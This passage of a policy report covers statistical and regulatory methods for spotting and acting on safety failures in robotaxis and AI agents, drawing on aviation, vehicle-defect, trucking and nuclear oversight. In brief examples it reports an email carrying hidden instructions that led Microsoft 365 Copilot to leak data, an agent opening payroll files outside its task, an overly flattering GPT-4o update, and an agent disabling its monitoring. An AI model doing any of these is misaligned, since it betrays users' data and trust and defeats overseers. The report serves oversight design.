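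The simplest baseline is the same system's rate in an earlier period. A comparison with other systems or with people can show whether that earlier rate was acceptable, but it requires more assumptions. Waymo first compared its cars with all drivers in the same cities. In October 2024 it gave more weight to the areas where its cars drove most, which have more crashes. This raised the human rate of injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, or 29%. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made Waymo's cars look safer without any change in how they drove. Waymo's current injury-crash rate is 82% below the human rate. Undoing a 29% increase in the human rate would reduce that gap to roughly 77%.

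Human drivers also underreport their crashes. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police, and adjusts its baseline accordingly. No similar correction exists for parking, where an analyst would need to know how many tickets human taxi drivers get per trip.

Minor events allow much faster comparisons than serious ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that the company's 6.1 million miles of testing with trained operators were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in minor collisions, but not in severe ones. At Waymo's current rate of about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 100 such crashes would take roughly 10 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used 648 Waymo crashes of all severities over 116 million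 miles. At that rate, 100 crashes take about 18 million miles.

### A sudden jump

Once there is a baseline, the analyst can ask how often chance alone would produce the latest count. If events happen independently at a steady average rate of m per week, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events in a week:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Suppose a fleet averages 2 wrong turns into bus lanes a week, and one week has 7. The probabilities of 0 to 6 events add up to 0.9955, so the probability of 7 or more is about 0.0045. If the fleet's average stayed at 2, it would have a week with 7 or more about once in four years.

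The test calculates how surprising the count would be if nothing had changed, so the result doesn't mean there is a 99.55% chance of a fault. The chance of a fault also depends on other evidence, such as whether the company installed an update the day before.

The baseline has to grow with exposure. If the fleet ran twice as many trips that week, the analyst should expect 4 events instead of 2. The probability of 7 or more is then 0.11, so a count of 7 would not be unusual. An analyst who forgot about the extra trips would raise a false alarm.

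The assumption that events are independent also often fails. If one road closure sends seven cars into the same bus lane, the seven violations share a single cause. Real counts therefore tend to vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, which leads to more false alarms. To check for this, an analyst can compare the variance of past weekly counts with their average. The two should be about equal if the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

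### A slow drift

A fault that develops gradually may never produce a single week with 7 events. A cumulative-sum chart detects it by carrying small excesses forward. Each week, the analyst adds the new count to a running score and subtracts an allowance. If the result is negative, the score resets to zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this week's count − allowance)

The allowance is usually about halfway between the normal rate and the rate the analyst wants to detect. An allowance of 3 is suitable for detecting a rise from 2 events a week to 4. In this invented example, the analyst investigates when the score reaches 5.

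| Week | Events | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5, so investigate |

No week came near 7 events, so the weekly Poisson test would not have raised an alarm. With these settings, both methods raise a false alarm about once in four years if the rate stays at 2. If the rate doubles to 4, the chart detects the change after about five weeks on average, compared with nine for the weekly test. If it rises only to 3, the chart takes about 15 weeks and the weekly test 30.

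The chart is slightly worse at detecting sudden jumps. A single week with 7 events triggers the Poisson test but adds only 4 to the chart's score. Both calculations take a fraction of a second, so it makes sense to run both, although this produces more false alarms.

### When nobody knows the exposure

Drug-safety analysts have a similar problem. They receive reports of side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug. One of their methods, the proportional reporting ratio, compares a side effect's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs.

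The same calculation works for AI. Suppose an authority has 1,000 reports about one chatbot, 40 of which concern a wrong drug dose, and 6,000 reports about other chatbots, 60 of which concern wrong doses.

ratio = (40 / 1,000) / (60 / 6,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

Wrong doses are four times as common among the reports about this chatbot as among the reports about the others, which is a good reason to look at the 40 cases. Only 2 such reports out of 50 would give the same ratio, but a chatbot with the ordinary share of 1% would have at least that many about 9% of the time. Analysts therefore usually set a minimum number of reports as well as a minimum ratio.

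The ratio does not measure how often a failure happens. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers without using mileage, has the same limit. A ratio can also rise when a product improves. If the chatbot's developer fixes an unrelated billing problem and the other 960 complaints fall to 460, the 40 wrong doses make up 8% of the reports and the ratio doubles, though the chatbot makes no more dosing errors than before.

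If an authority knows who uses a system, it can compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) tested this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, went through the reports in the order they arrived, and looked for any group with at least twice its expected share. Their methods identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, by the end of March 2021. When they required three times the expected share, the methods needed 70 to 111 reports.

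This is encouraging for small AI databases, because a few dozen reports can be enough. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look for one side effect, myocarditis. An authority watching a new AI agent has to look for many kinds of failure at once, most of which will turn out to be harmless.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose an authority tracks 500 categories of failure, each with an average of 2 events a week, and investigates any category that reaches 7 in a week. Even if nothing is wrong, each category has a 0.0045 probability of reaching 7 in a given week. The authority will therefore average 500 × 0.0045, or about 2.3, false alarms a week, which is nearly 120 a year.

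Testing a single category repeatedly also causes false alarms. If the category's true rate never changes, the chance of at least one alarm in 52 weekly tests is about 21%. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration often uses a method that sets a stricter threshold to account for repeated tests.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real faults. A common rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5%, each of the 500 tests may have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.0001, which raises the threshold from 7 events to 10. The table shows the delay when a real fault triples the rate in one category, from 2 events a week to 6.

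| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms across 500 categories | Average time to detect a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more events in a week | About 2.3 a week | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 or more events in a week | About one in 43 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 7 or more events in each of two consecutive weeks | About one in two years | 9 weeks |

Waiting for a second high week does better on both measures than raising the threshold to 10. However, it would miss a fault that lasted only a few days, such as a bad update that the company quickly withdrew. It also delays every warning by at least a week, which may be unacceptable for a failure that could kill someone.

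How much the correction weakens detection depends on the method. Dai and colleagues found that allowing for 29 groups delayed their alarms only slightly, because evidence kept accumulating as reports arrived. A weekly test that starts over every Monday discards the previous week's evidence, so a strict threshold weakens it far more.

Some false alarms are worth tolerating. Suppose that five of the 500 categories really have tripled. The threshold of 7 then produces about two genuine alarms and two false ones a week. If a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in an hour by reading the cases, the authority can find faults within three weeks with little extra work. If every alarm leads to a public investigation or takes cars off the road, the authority needs a stricter rule. It can also set different thresholds for different failures, such as a low one for passing school buses and a high one for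 parking.

### When the count changes but the risk does not

None of these calculations can correct for a change in how people report. If a company adds a complaint button to its app, complaints may double in a week even though the product is the same. California's wider crash-reporting rule is likely to have a similar effect. The California DMV set August 26, 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and September 30 as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. The reports on immobilized cars are new, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with, and the first year of data can do little more than set a baseline.

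Publicity can also increase reports. After a news story about agents that delete files, people may report lost files they would otherwise have ignored, including some they lost months ago. Sorting reports by the date of the event, not the date of the report, helps to show whether the story or an update caused the increase. If it was an update, most of the reported events will have happened since then, whereas a news story will also prompt many reports of older events.

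Some groups consistently report more than others. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this when there is a reasonable limit on the difference. Suppose a group has 1.75 times its expected share of the reports, and its members are at most 25% more likely than average to report a given harm. Then the group suffers the harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If its members might be twice as likely to report, this minimum falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that the group is worse off. This matters for AI agents because a business with its own security team will probably report far more violations than a person working alone.

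Software updates can also make an old baseline useless, but calculating a new one after every release leaves very little data for each. Dividing the 648 crashes in Jang's study evenly among four cities and ten software versions would leave about 16 for each combination.

Jang's solution, borrowed from insurance, is to combine a group's own record with the average for all groups. In its simplest form, the estimate is

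estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

where Z is between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of data. In Jang's analysis, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 for the four cities. If a city with a Z of 0.3 had 10 crashes per million miles against an average of 5.6, the estimate would be 6.9. This prevents an analyst from overreacting to a few unlucky weeks in a new city. It can also conceal a real problem there, because the calculation gives most of the weight to other places.

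Gradual releases allow a cleaner comparison. If a company installs an update in a fifth of its cars and sends them to the same streets as the rest, those cars should have about a fifth of the violations, unless the update changes the violation rate. If they have 12 of 30 violations instead of 6, the probability of a count that high by chance is about 1%. Weather, publicity and reporting habits affect both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

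Counts are least reliable when someone has a reason to lower them. For example, if a company has made its cars brake more gently to stay under California's hard-braking threshold, an inspector with access to the logs could find an unusual number of events just below it. Another warning sign is a sharp fall in harmless events while harmful ones, which are harder to hide, stay level. An authority can reduce the temptation to lower counts by penalizing concealment instead of a high count.

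### Deciding what a person should read first

A small statistical excess can be more urgent than a large one. Suppose one group has 100 more illegal stops a week than usual, and another has 2 more cases of passing a stopped school bus. For illustration, assume that one illegal stop in 10 million leads to a serious injury, and one school bus violation in 5,000. The two extra school bus violations then carry 40 times as much risk of serious injury as the 100 extra stops. These probabilities are hard to estimate, but even a rough division into high, medium and low would rank the school bus violations first.

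Reading the individual cases can change what a count means. Between July 2024 and February 2025, Waymo reported 38 crashes that involved an alleged injury or an airbag. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reviewed them and judged that 34 were mostly or entirely other people's fault. In 16 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo car or caused a pile-up that involved one. Only one crash was clearly Waymo's fault. The car pushed a plastic crate into the path of a scooter. Waymo supplied the descriptions, so the split may be too favourable to the company. But an engineer would learn more from the crate incident than from many crashes in which another driver hit a stopped Waymo car.

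Rates can also change by chance. Robotaxi Tracker shows Waymo's collisions rising from 6.2 to 7.1 per 100,000 trips between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. With about 165 collisions in one quarter and 266 in the next, a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. The rise alone would be a poor reason to open an investigation, but a reviewer would have a better reason if they read the extra cases and found that many involved the same type of junction.

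For chatbots and agents, a reviewer often has nothing to compare the cases with. Gomez and colleagues argue that, for harms that occur continuously, such as distress among some chatbot users, an authority should act when the rate changes abnormally, not whenever harm is present. Banks treat fraud losses this way. But too few AI incidents have been recorded to set a reliable baseline. Developers hold most of the data that could provide one, so until they share it, they in effect decide for themselves what is normal.

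### Sorting reports with language models

Nobody can read millions of complaints, so companies and researchers increasingly use software to sort them. A language model can assign each report to a category, such as "invented source" or "action outside the task". Or a program can group reports by similar wording, without fixed categories, which may reveal a type of failure nobody had thought of.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) discusses two approaches to collecting reports: looking for a specific harm and leaving room for unexpected trends. One of its examples, SCRIBE, clusters recent feedback from clinicians to look for errors that could affect patient safety. Because SCRIBE does this in hindsight rather than as each report arrives, it can help explain a pattern but doesn't yet provide early warning.

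Little published evidence shows how often language models misclassify AI incident reports. An authority should therefore measure the error rate on its own reports by having people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The most important measures are the share of serious reports that the model misses and the share of its warnings that are false.

A model can seem accurate and still produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reports describe a serious precursor. If a model finds 90 of them and wrongly selects 2% of the other 99,900, it gives reviewers 90 serious reports and 1,998 others, so only about 4% of its selections are correct. Reviewers still have only about 2,100 reports to read instead of 100,000, which may make the model worth using.

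The ten serious reports the model missed are much harder to find. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of the roughly 98,000 discarded reports will probably find none of them. Finding none shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 discarded reports are serious, so the model could have missed as many as 290. A better check is to add known serious cases to the incoming reports and see how many the model selects. These should include unusual cases, because a model is most likely to miss a failure that doesn't resemble earlier reports.

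Sorting errors can also create false trends. If a model always misses 10% of file-access violations, the measured rate will be too low, but an increase will still be visible. If the authority then switches to a model that misses none, the count will rise by 11% even if the agents behave the same way. To avoid this, the authority can run the new model on the old reports before comparing the two periods, if it kept the original text.

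## Deciding when a pattern calls for action

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport (DCA), killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter above the river's eastern shore, at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

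There had been many near misses. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations, mostly take-offs and landings. In 15,214 cases, or about one operation in 62, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, more than two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The figures come from radar, which doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, though the 85 closest are harder to dismiss.

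Suppose the FAA would accept one collision here in 1,000 years. With 26 very close encounters a year, the earlier formula for estimating serious events from minor ones gives a limit of one failure of the remaining safeguards in 26,000 encounters. The main safeguard was the pilots' eyesight. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy cites a model of two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight. The chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. Luck also prevents some collisions, since most close encounters aren't on an exact collision course, but it is doubtful that luck and eyesight together were reliable enough.

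### How the FAA missed the pattern

The FAA was already monitoring collision risk across the country, but it combined all the traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately. Reagan National did not stand out in these analyses. By one common measure, airliners' collision-avoidance systems ordered crews to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. But the systems don't give these orders to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so the measure could not include encounters at the place where the two aircraft collided.

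The FAA also had an automated tool that searched radar data for risky encounters and sent them to reviewers. It produced 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. Homendy explains that they mostly checked whether each case complied with the rules, and did not normally look for pilots' own reports. A close pass could comply if a helicopter pilot had agreed to keep clear by sight, so a reviewer could correctly close hundreds of cases without asking why there were so many.

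The FAA did not routinely aggregate the distances between aircraft that its systems recorded. In 2022 the agency introduced a process for studying groups of encounters and their causes, then stopped it after three months to revise it. By the time of the final report, the FAA was using the revised version only in limited areas.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of local controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members told investigators they never got a formal answer, and the NTSB found no record of the request. In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the area of the 2025 collision. The charting office refused because its specification used hotspots only for ground movements.

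Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had triggered an airliner's collision warning. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army battalion that flew Route 4 had no hazard reports about the route and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, which would have shown that they often flew too high. On the northern part of the route, 260 of 523 flights exceeded the maximum height at least once. The helicopter in the accident was at about 278 feet when it hit the airliner.

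The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airspace between March 2013 and March 2024, and only 90 described close calls between helicopters and airplanes. Still, the controllers had identified the right place in advance, and moving helicopters away from it was not technically difficult. The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* shows that the agency restricted helicopter traffic there before the end of January 2025. In March, the agency removed that section of Route 4 from the charts.

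The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. This would make them easier to count and compare, but somebody would also have to decide how many are too many.

### The ignition switch

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, missed a pattern despite having a system designed to find them. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers in crashes that killed more than 200 people. The act led to early-warning reporting, under which manufacturers regularly send NHTSA counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, and information about deaths and injuries.

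Some General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the air bags, power steering and power brakes. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). The office put the toll at more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

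NHTSA had information linking the switch to fatal crashes as early as 2007, as The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* recounts. Its staff had noticed that air bags were failing to inflate, but the agency decided not to investigate. Morgan (2015) writes in *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report* that NHTSA did not document its reasons and stopped monitoring the problem in 2008 when the employee responsible left.

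The categories in the data made the fault harder to find. Foley & Lardner's *DOT Issues Scathing Internal Report of NHTSA's Defect Investigation Processes* notes that there were only 24 broad categories and similar problems often ended up in different ones. One owner might report a stalled engine and another an air bag that didn't inflate, although the same switch had caused both. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, complained that the data didn't include the location of the air bag in the car.

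NHTSA also set a high bar for opening an investigation. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, it favoured problems that were likely to end in a recall, so its staff did much of the investigating before officially opening a case. This keeps a small agency from pursuing weak cases, but a strange failure with no known cause may never get the official investigation that could explain it.

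GM shared the blame with NHTSA. NHTSA admitted that it had failed to challenge incomplete answers from GM, and GM later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had concealed the defect. But a rule requiring cases of unexplained air-bag failure to stay open, with a named person in charge, would at least have kept the problem from being forgotten when one employee left.

### Scores for trucking companies

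The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, bases its response on a score. Roadside inspectors record violations such as worn brakes or too many hours at the wheel. The agency gives each violation a weight, which is higher for serious and recent ones, and adds up two years of these weights. It adjusts the total for exposure, such as the number of inspections, and ranks the company against others with a similar amount of data. The result is a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst.

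A general freight company reaches the threshold for intervention at the 65th percentile for unsafe driving, crashes or working hours, and at the 80th for vehicle maintenance. The thresholds for bus companies are lower, at the 50th and 65th percentiles, because a bus crash can hurt more people. A company above a threshold may get a warning letter, more roadside inspections or an investigation. Regulators can close a company only after an investigator finds evidence that it is unfit to operate or an imminent danger.

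The warning letters seem to help. In a University of Michigan evaluation of the system's trial, published in 2011, more than four in five companies that got a letter had no score above a threshold a year later, compared with a little over half of similar companies that got no letter. Without that comparison group, the letters would have appeared to solve many problems that were going away anyway. Better scores don't necessarily mean fewer crashes, though.

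GAO questioned in 2014 whether the scores measured danger accurately. For 593 of the roughly 750 rules it examined, fewer than 1% of companies had a violation, which made it hard to link those violations to crashes. Most companies were small and had too few inspections for a reliable comparison. In 2015 Congress required the agency to remove freight companies' percentiles from public view.

In November 2024 FMCSA announced a simpler method, with two severity weights instead of ten and higher thresholds for the categories that predict crashes poorly. Companies can already ask the state that recorded a violation to correct the record, but the officer who reported the violation may have the final say. In 2025 the agency proposed that states offer up to three stages of review. Companies can also ask FMCSA to exclude certain crashes that their drivers could not have prevented, such as being hit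 from behind. Robotaxi operators would have good reason to want the same option.

A percentile would be a poor trigger for action on AI companies because it only ranks them against each other. If every trucking company halved its violations, just as many would be above the thresholds, and if every company got worse, the ranking would not show it. A percentile would also mean very little with only a few robotaxi operators or leading AI developers to compare. A fixed rate, such as one school bus violation per million miles, would avoid both problems.

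### The nuclear action matrix

The NRC, the nuclear regulator, uses fixed levels of risk. Since 2000 it has colour-coded inspection findings and performance indicators at each power plant. For findings about reactor safety, the colour generally depends on how much the fault raised the chance of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million per year, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red more than that. An indicator can change colour when a count passes a limit. For example, one indicator turns white after more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation.

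The colours determine a plant's column in the action matrix, shown here in simplified form.

| Column | Results that put a plant there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white | An extra inspection, which checks the plant's own analysis of the cause |
| 3 | One yellow, or three white in related areas | A broader inspection, which also looks for shared causes |
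| 4 | One red, several yellow, or a long stay in column 3 | A wide review of how the company runs the plant, and possibly orders |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the plant can operate safely | The plant may not operate |

The plant's owner can present its own evidence before the NRC decides the colour of a serious finding, and has 30 days to appeal afterwards. NRC staff can depart from the matrix only with senior management's approval, which leaves room for judgement but prevents an inspector from ignoring a bad result on their own.

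The matrix can keep attention on a problem for years. Arkansas Nuclear One entered column 4 in 2015 after two yellow findings and returned to column 1 in 2018, after a long programme of improvements. We cannot know how quickly the owner would have acted without the matrix, and there are too few plants for a good statistical test.

The matrix can trigger action only on faults that somebody has found. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining, even though the plant's performance indicators were all green. The matrix is also open to political pressure. An executive order in May 2025 told the NRC to revise its oversight process to reduce "unnecessary burdens", which could lead it to remove useful checks as well as useless ones.

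### An action ladder for AI

An AI authority could borrow the graduated responses of these systems, with five steps that each require stronger evidence than the last. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence needed | Deadline | Who decides | How the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One puzzling case, or a count above its normal range | Answer in 5 working days | An analyst | Supply missing exposure data, or show that reports are duplicates |
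| Causal analysis | Several cases that may share a cause, or one near miss | First findings in 10 days, full analysis in 30 | A case manager | Ask a second reviewer to check the grouping |
| Required correction | A likely cause, or a repeated failure that the company can't explain | Usually 30 to 60 days, less for a dangerous fault | The head of the safety office | Propose another remedy, or request a hearing before the deadline |
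| Restricted use | A credible route to serious harm before a correction is ready, or a missed correction deadline | At once if the danger is urgent, otherwise 7 days | A panel of senior officials | A hearing within 10 days, with the restriction in force meanwhile |
| Suspension | A serious danger that no narrower restriction would control | At once | The head of the authority | An independent hearing within 5 days, then a court |

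Suppose an agent opens payroll files outside its task at three companies in a week. An analyst asks the developer how many similar cases there are and how many tasks the agent performed. The developer finds 40 cases, nearly all since an update, so the case manager requires a causal analysis. If the update turns out to be the cause, the authority can order a correction. If some of those agents could also send email, the panel can require human approval for every payroll request until the correction is ready. Customers who use the agent to book meeting rooms can keep using it.

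The authority doesn't have to take the steps in order. A single red finding can put a nuclear plant in column 4, and a single robotaxi that accelerates towards children should be enough to restrict a fleet. The authority can also restrict a system while the causal analysis continues, as the FAA did when it kept helicopters away from the runway long before the NTSB finished its report.

The most important record may be the one explaining a decision not to act. It should give the reason, the person responsible and a date for review. If NHTSA had kept such a record for the air-bag failures, the next employee could have picked up the case in 2008. A rule requiring the FAA to answer safety proposals from local staff within, say, 60 days would also have helped the controllers in Washington.

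California's DMV already has powers over driverless cars like those in the top two steps, because companies need its permit to operate. Developers usually don't need a permit to sell an AI agent, so an authority would need a law allowing it to order a restriction. Without such a law, it could still ask questions and publicly report that a company had refused to answer.

### What an investigator needs from an agent's developer

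The second step depends on whether anyone can find out why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are the points at which the agent's behaviour went wrong, whether by overlooking something, misinterpreting it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

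One event can have causes in all three groups. These are some possible explanations for the payroll case, with the records that would help test them.

| Possible explanation | Group | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| An update rewarded finishing tasks even if the agent broke limits | System | Training changes, and access to the old and new versions |
| The customer gave the agent access to every folder | Contextual | Permissions and the file system's own log |
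| A document contained a hidden instruction to open the file | Contextual | Everything the agent read before it acted |
| The agent took "check the staff list" to include salaries | Cognitive | The user's request and the model's written reasoning |

The explanations require different fixes by different people. If the customer gave the agent too much access, retraining the model would be slow and might not work. If the update caused the problem, tightening permissions at one company would leave every other customer exposed.

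Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include basic facts, such as the model version and the agent's tools, and the relevant parts of the activity log, with private details removed. The developer should keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system and details of what each tool did, and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators may need secure access to the model itself to recreate the failure.

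These records may not last long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI normally stored nothing. The first question to a developer should therefore come with an order to preserve the relevant logs.

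Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders can't tell from the public account whether Copilot failed to identify the instructions as an attacker's or identified them and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and details of the defences before and after the fix to judge how much risk remained.

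Even complete records may not establish the cause. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to the Copilot case but don't test whether two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion. An authority should therefore accept "probable cause" as enough for a correction, and should not let a company delay a restriction by saying its analysis is unfinished.

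### Fixed triggers and discretion

With a fixed trigger, companies know in advance what will happen, and it is harder for an official to do nothing. If the FAA had required a review of any route with more than one very close encounter a month, Route 4 would probably have qualified years before the collision. A trigger also protects companies from an official who treats one operator more harshly than another.

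Fixed triggers fail when they measure the wrong thing, as the collision-avoidance data did in Washington. They also give companies a number to stay under. The authority should therefore check a random sample of the cases that companies classify as harmless, and it needs to be able to act even when the count is below the threshold.

Discretion is better for new kinds of failure, since nobody can write a threshold for something that hasn't happened yet. But inaction is usually the easiest choice for a busy official, because opening a case takes work and annoys a company, while closing it takes a minute and rarely has consequences. In 2007, NHTSA's staff had discretion to investigate the air-bag failures and decided not to.

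A sensible compromise is to fix the trigger for a response but let officials choose the response. When violations cross the threshold, officials would have to question the company and put their decision in writing, but they wouldn't have to impose a penalty. They could skip the question if the explanation was obvious, such as a road closure that sent seven robotaxis into the same bus lane, but they would have to record that explanation. A few very dangerous events, such as an agent disabling its monitoring outside a test, should lead directly to a causal analysis.

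### The cost of false alarms

The evidence an authority needs depends on the cost of acting. A restriction is worthwhile, in simple terms, if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the suspected fault is real, B is the harm the restriction would prevent if it is real, and C is the cost of the restriction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the payroll agent has a serious fault, which would cause $3 million of harm during a month-long investigation. The expected harm is $300,000. Requiring human approval for payroll requests might cost customers $100,000 in lost time, so it is worth doing. Suspending the agent might cost them $2 million, which would make sense only if the probability were above 67%.

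By this reasoning, the authority should order the approval step even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. That is hard to defend in public, particularly to the nine developers whose systems were fine. It helps to state clearly that a restriction is a precaution and not a finding of fault. The calculation leaves out harm that is hard to measure in money, and the probability will often be little better than a guess. But the calculation shows why evidence too weak to justify a suspension can still justify a narrow restriction.

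People also stop paying attention to alarms that are often false. Air traffic controllers' screens flash and sound an alert when two aircraft may be in conflict, and Homendy cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of these are nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the Washington collision, such an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. He responded to the final one about six seconds after it began, but he had been finishing a conversation with another helicopter, so it isn't clear that alarm fatigue delayed him. However, the alert looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was, and the NTSB wants the FAA to change that. An AI authority could make the same mistake by sending identical letters about a car that parked badly and a car that illegally passed a school bus.

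An unnecessary restriction does less damage if it ends quickly. For most faults, the authority could let a restriction expire after 30 days unless it found new evidence. If a fault could kill someone, the restriction should remain until the company can show that it is no longer needed, because otherwise a backlog at the authority could allow an unrepaired system back into use.

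## Checking that a fix has worked

Before an authority lifts a restriction, somebody has to show that the fault is gone. For self-driving cars in the United States, the public record of a repair is usually a software recall, though the cars rarely go back to a garage. The company decides that its software has a safety defect, reports the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, and sends new software to the cars. The update may come months before the report. Waymo's May 2025 recall over collisions with chains and gates covered only software older than a November 2024 release, according to its report to NHTSA.

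A recall report shows that the company changed something, or promised to, but not that the change worked. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after one software fix and to enter closed freeway lanes after another.

### School buses

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September it had installed the release widely. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and emergency vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

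Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Police did not issue a citation. A video taken in Atlanta that day, possibly of the same event, showed a Waymo car driving around the front of a stopped bus near children getting off.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. It opened an investigation on October 17 with the Atlanta video as its only case, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been other cases.

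The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review bus camera footage that it already had but hadn't looked at, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By early December, the district had found 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the first week of classes in August. None of its bus drivers had reported one. Claims Journal reported that in one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

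Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were illegally passing school buses more often, and identified the cause. On October 30 a company safety committee decided to install a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. All the affected cars had it by November 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving for four hours each morning and four hours each evening on school days. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

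Waymo decided on December 2 to issue a recall and filed the report on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and said there had been no collisions.

The violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Two days later, Austin's school district recorded another violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route. By late January it had documented 23 in all, and Atlanta's schools had documented nine, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety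 Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

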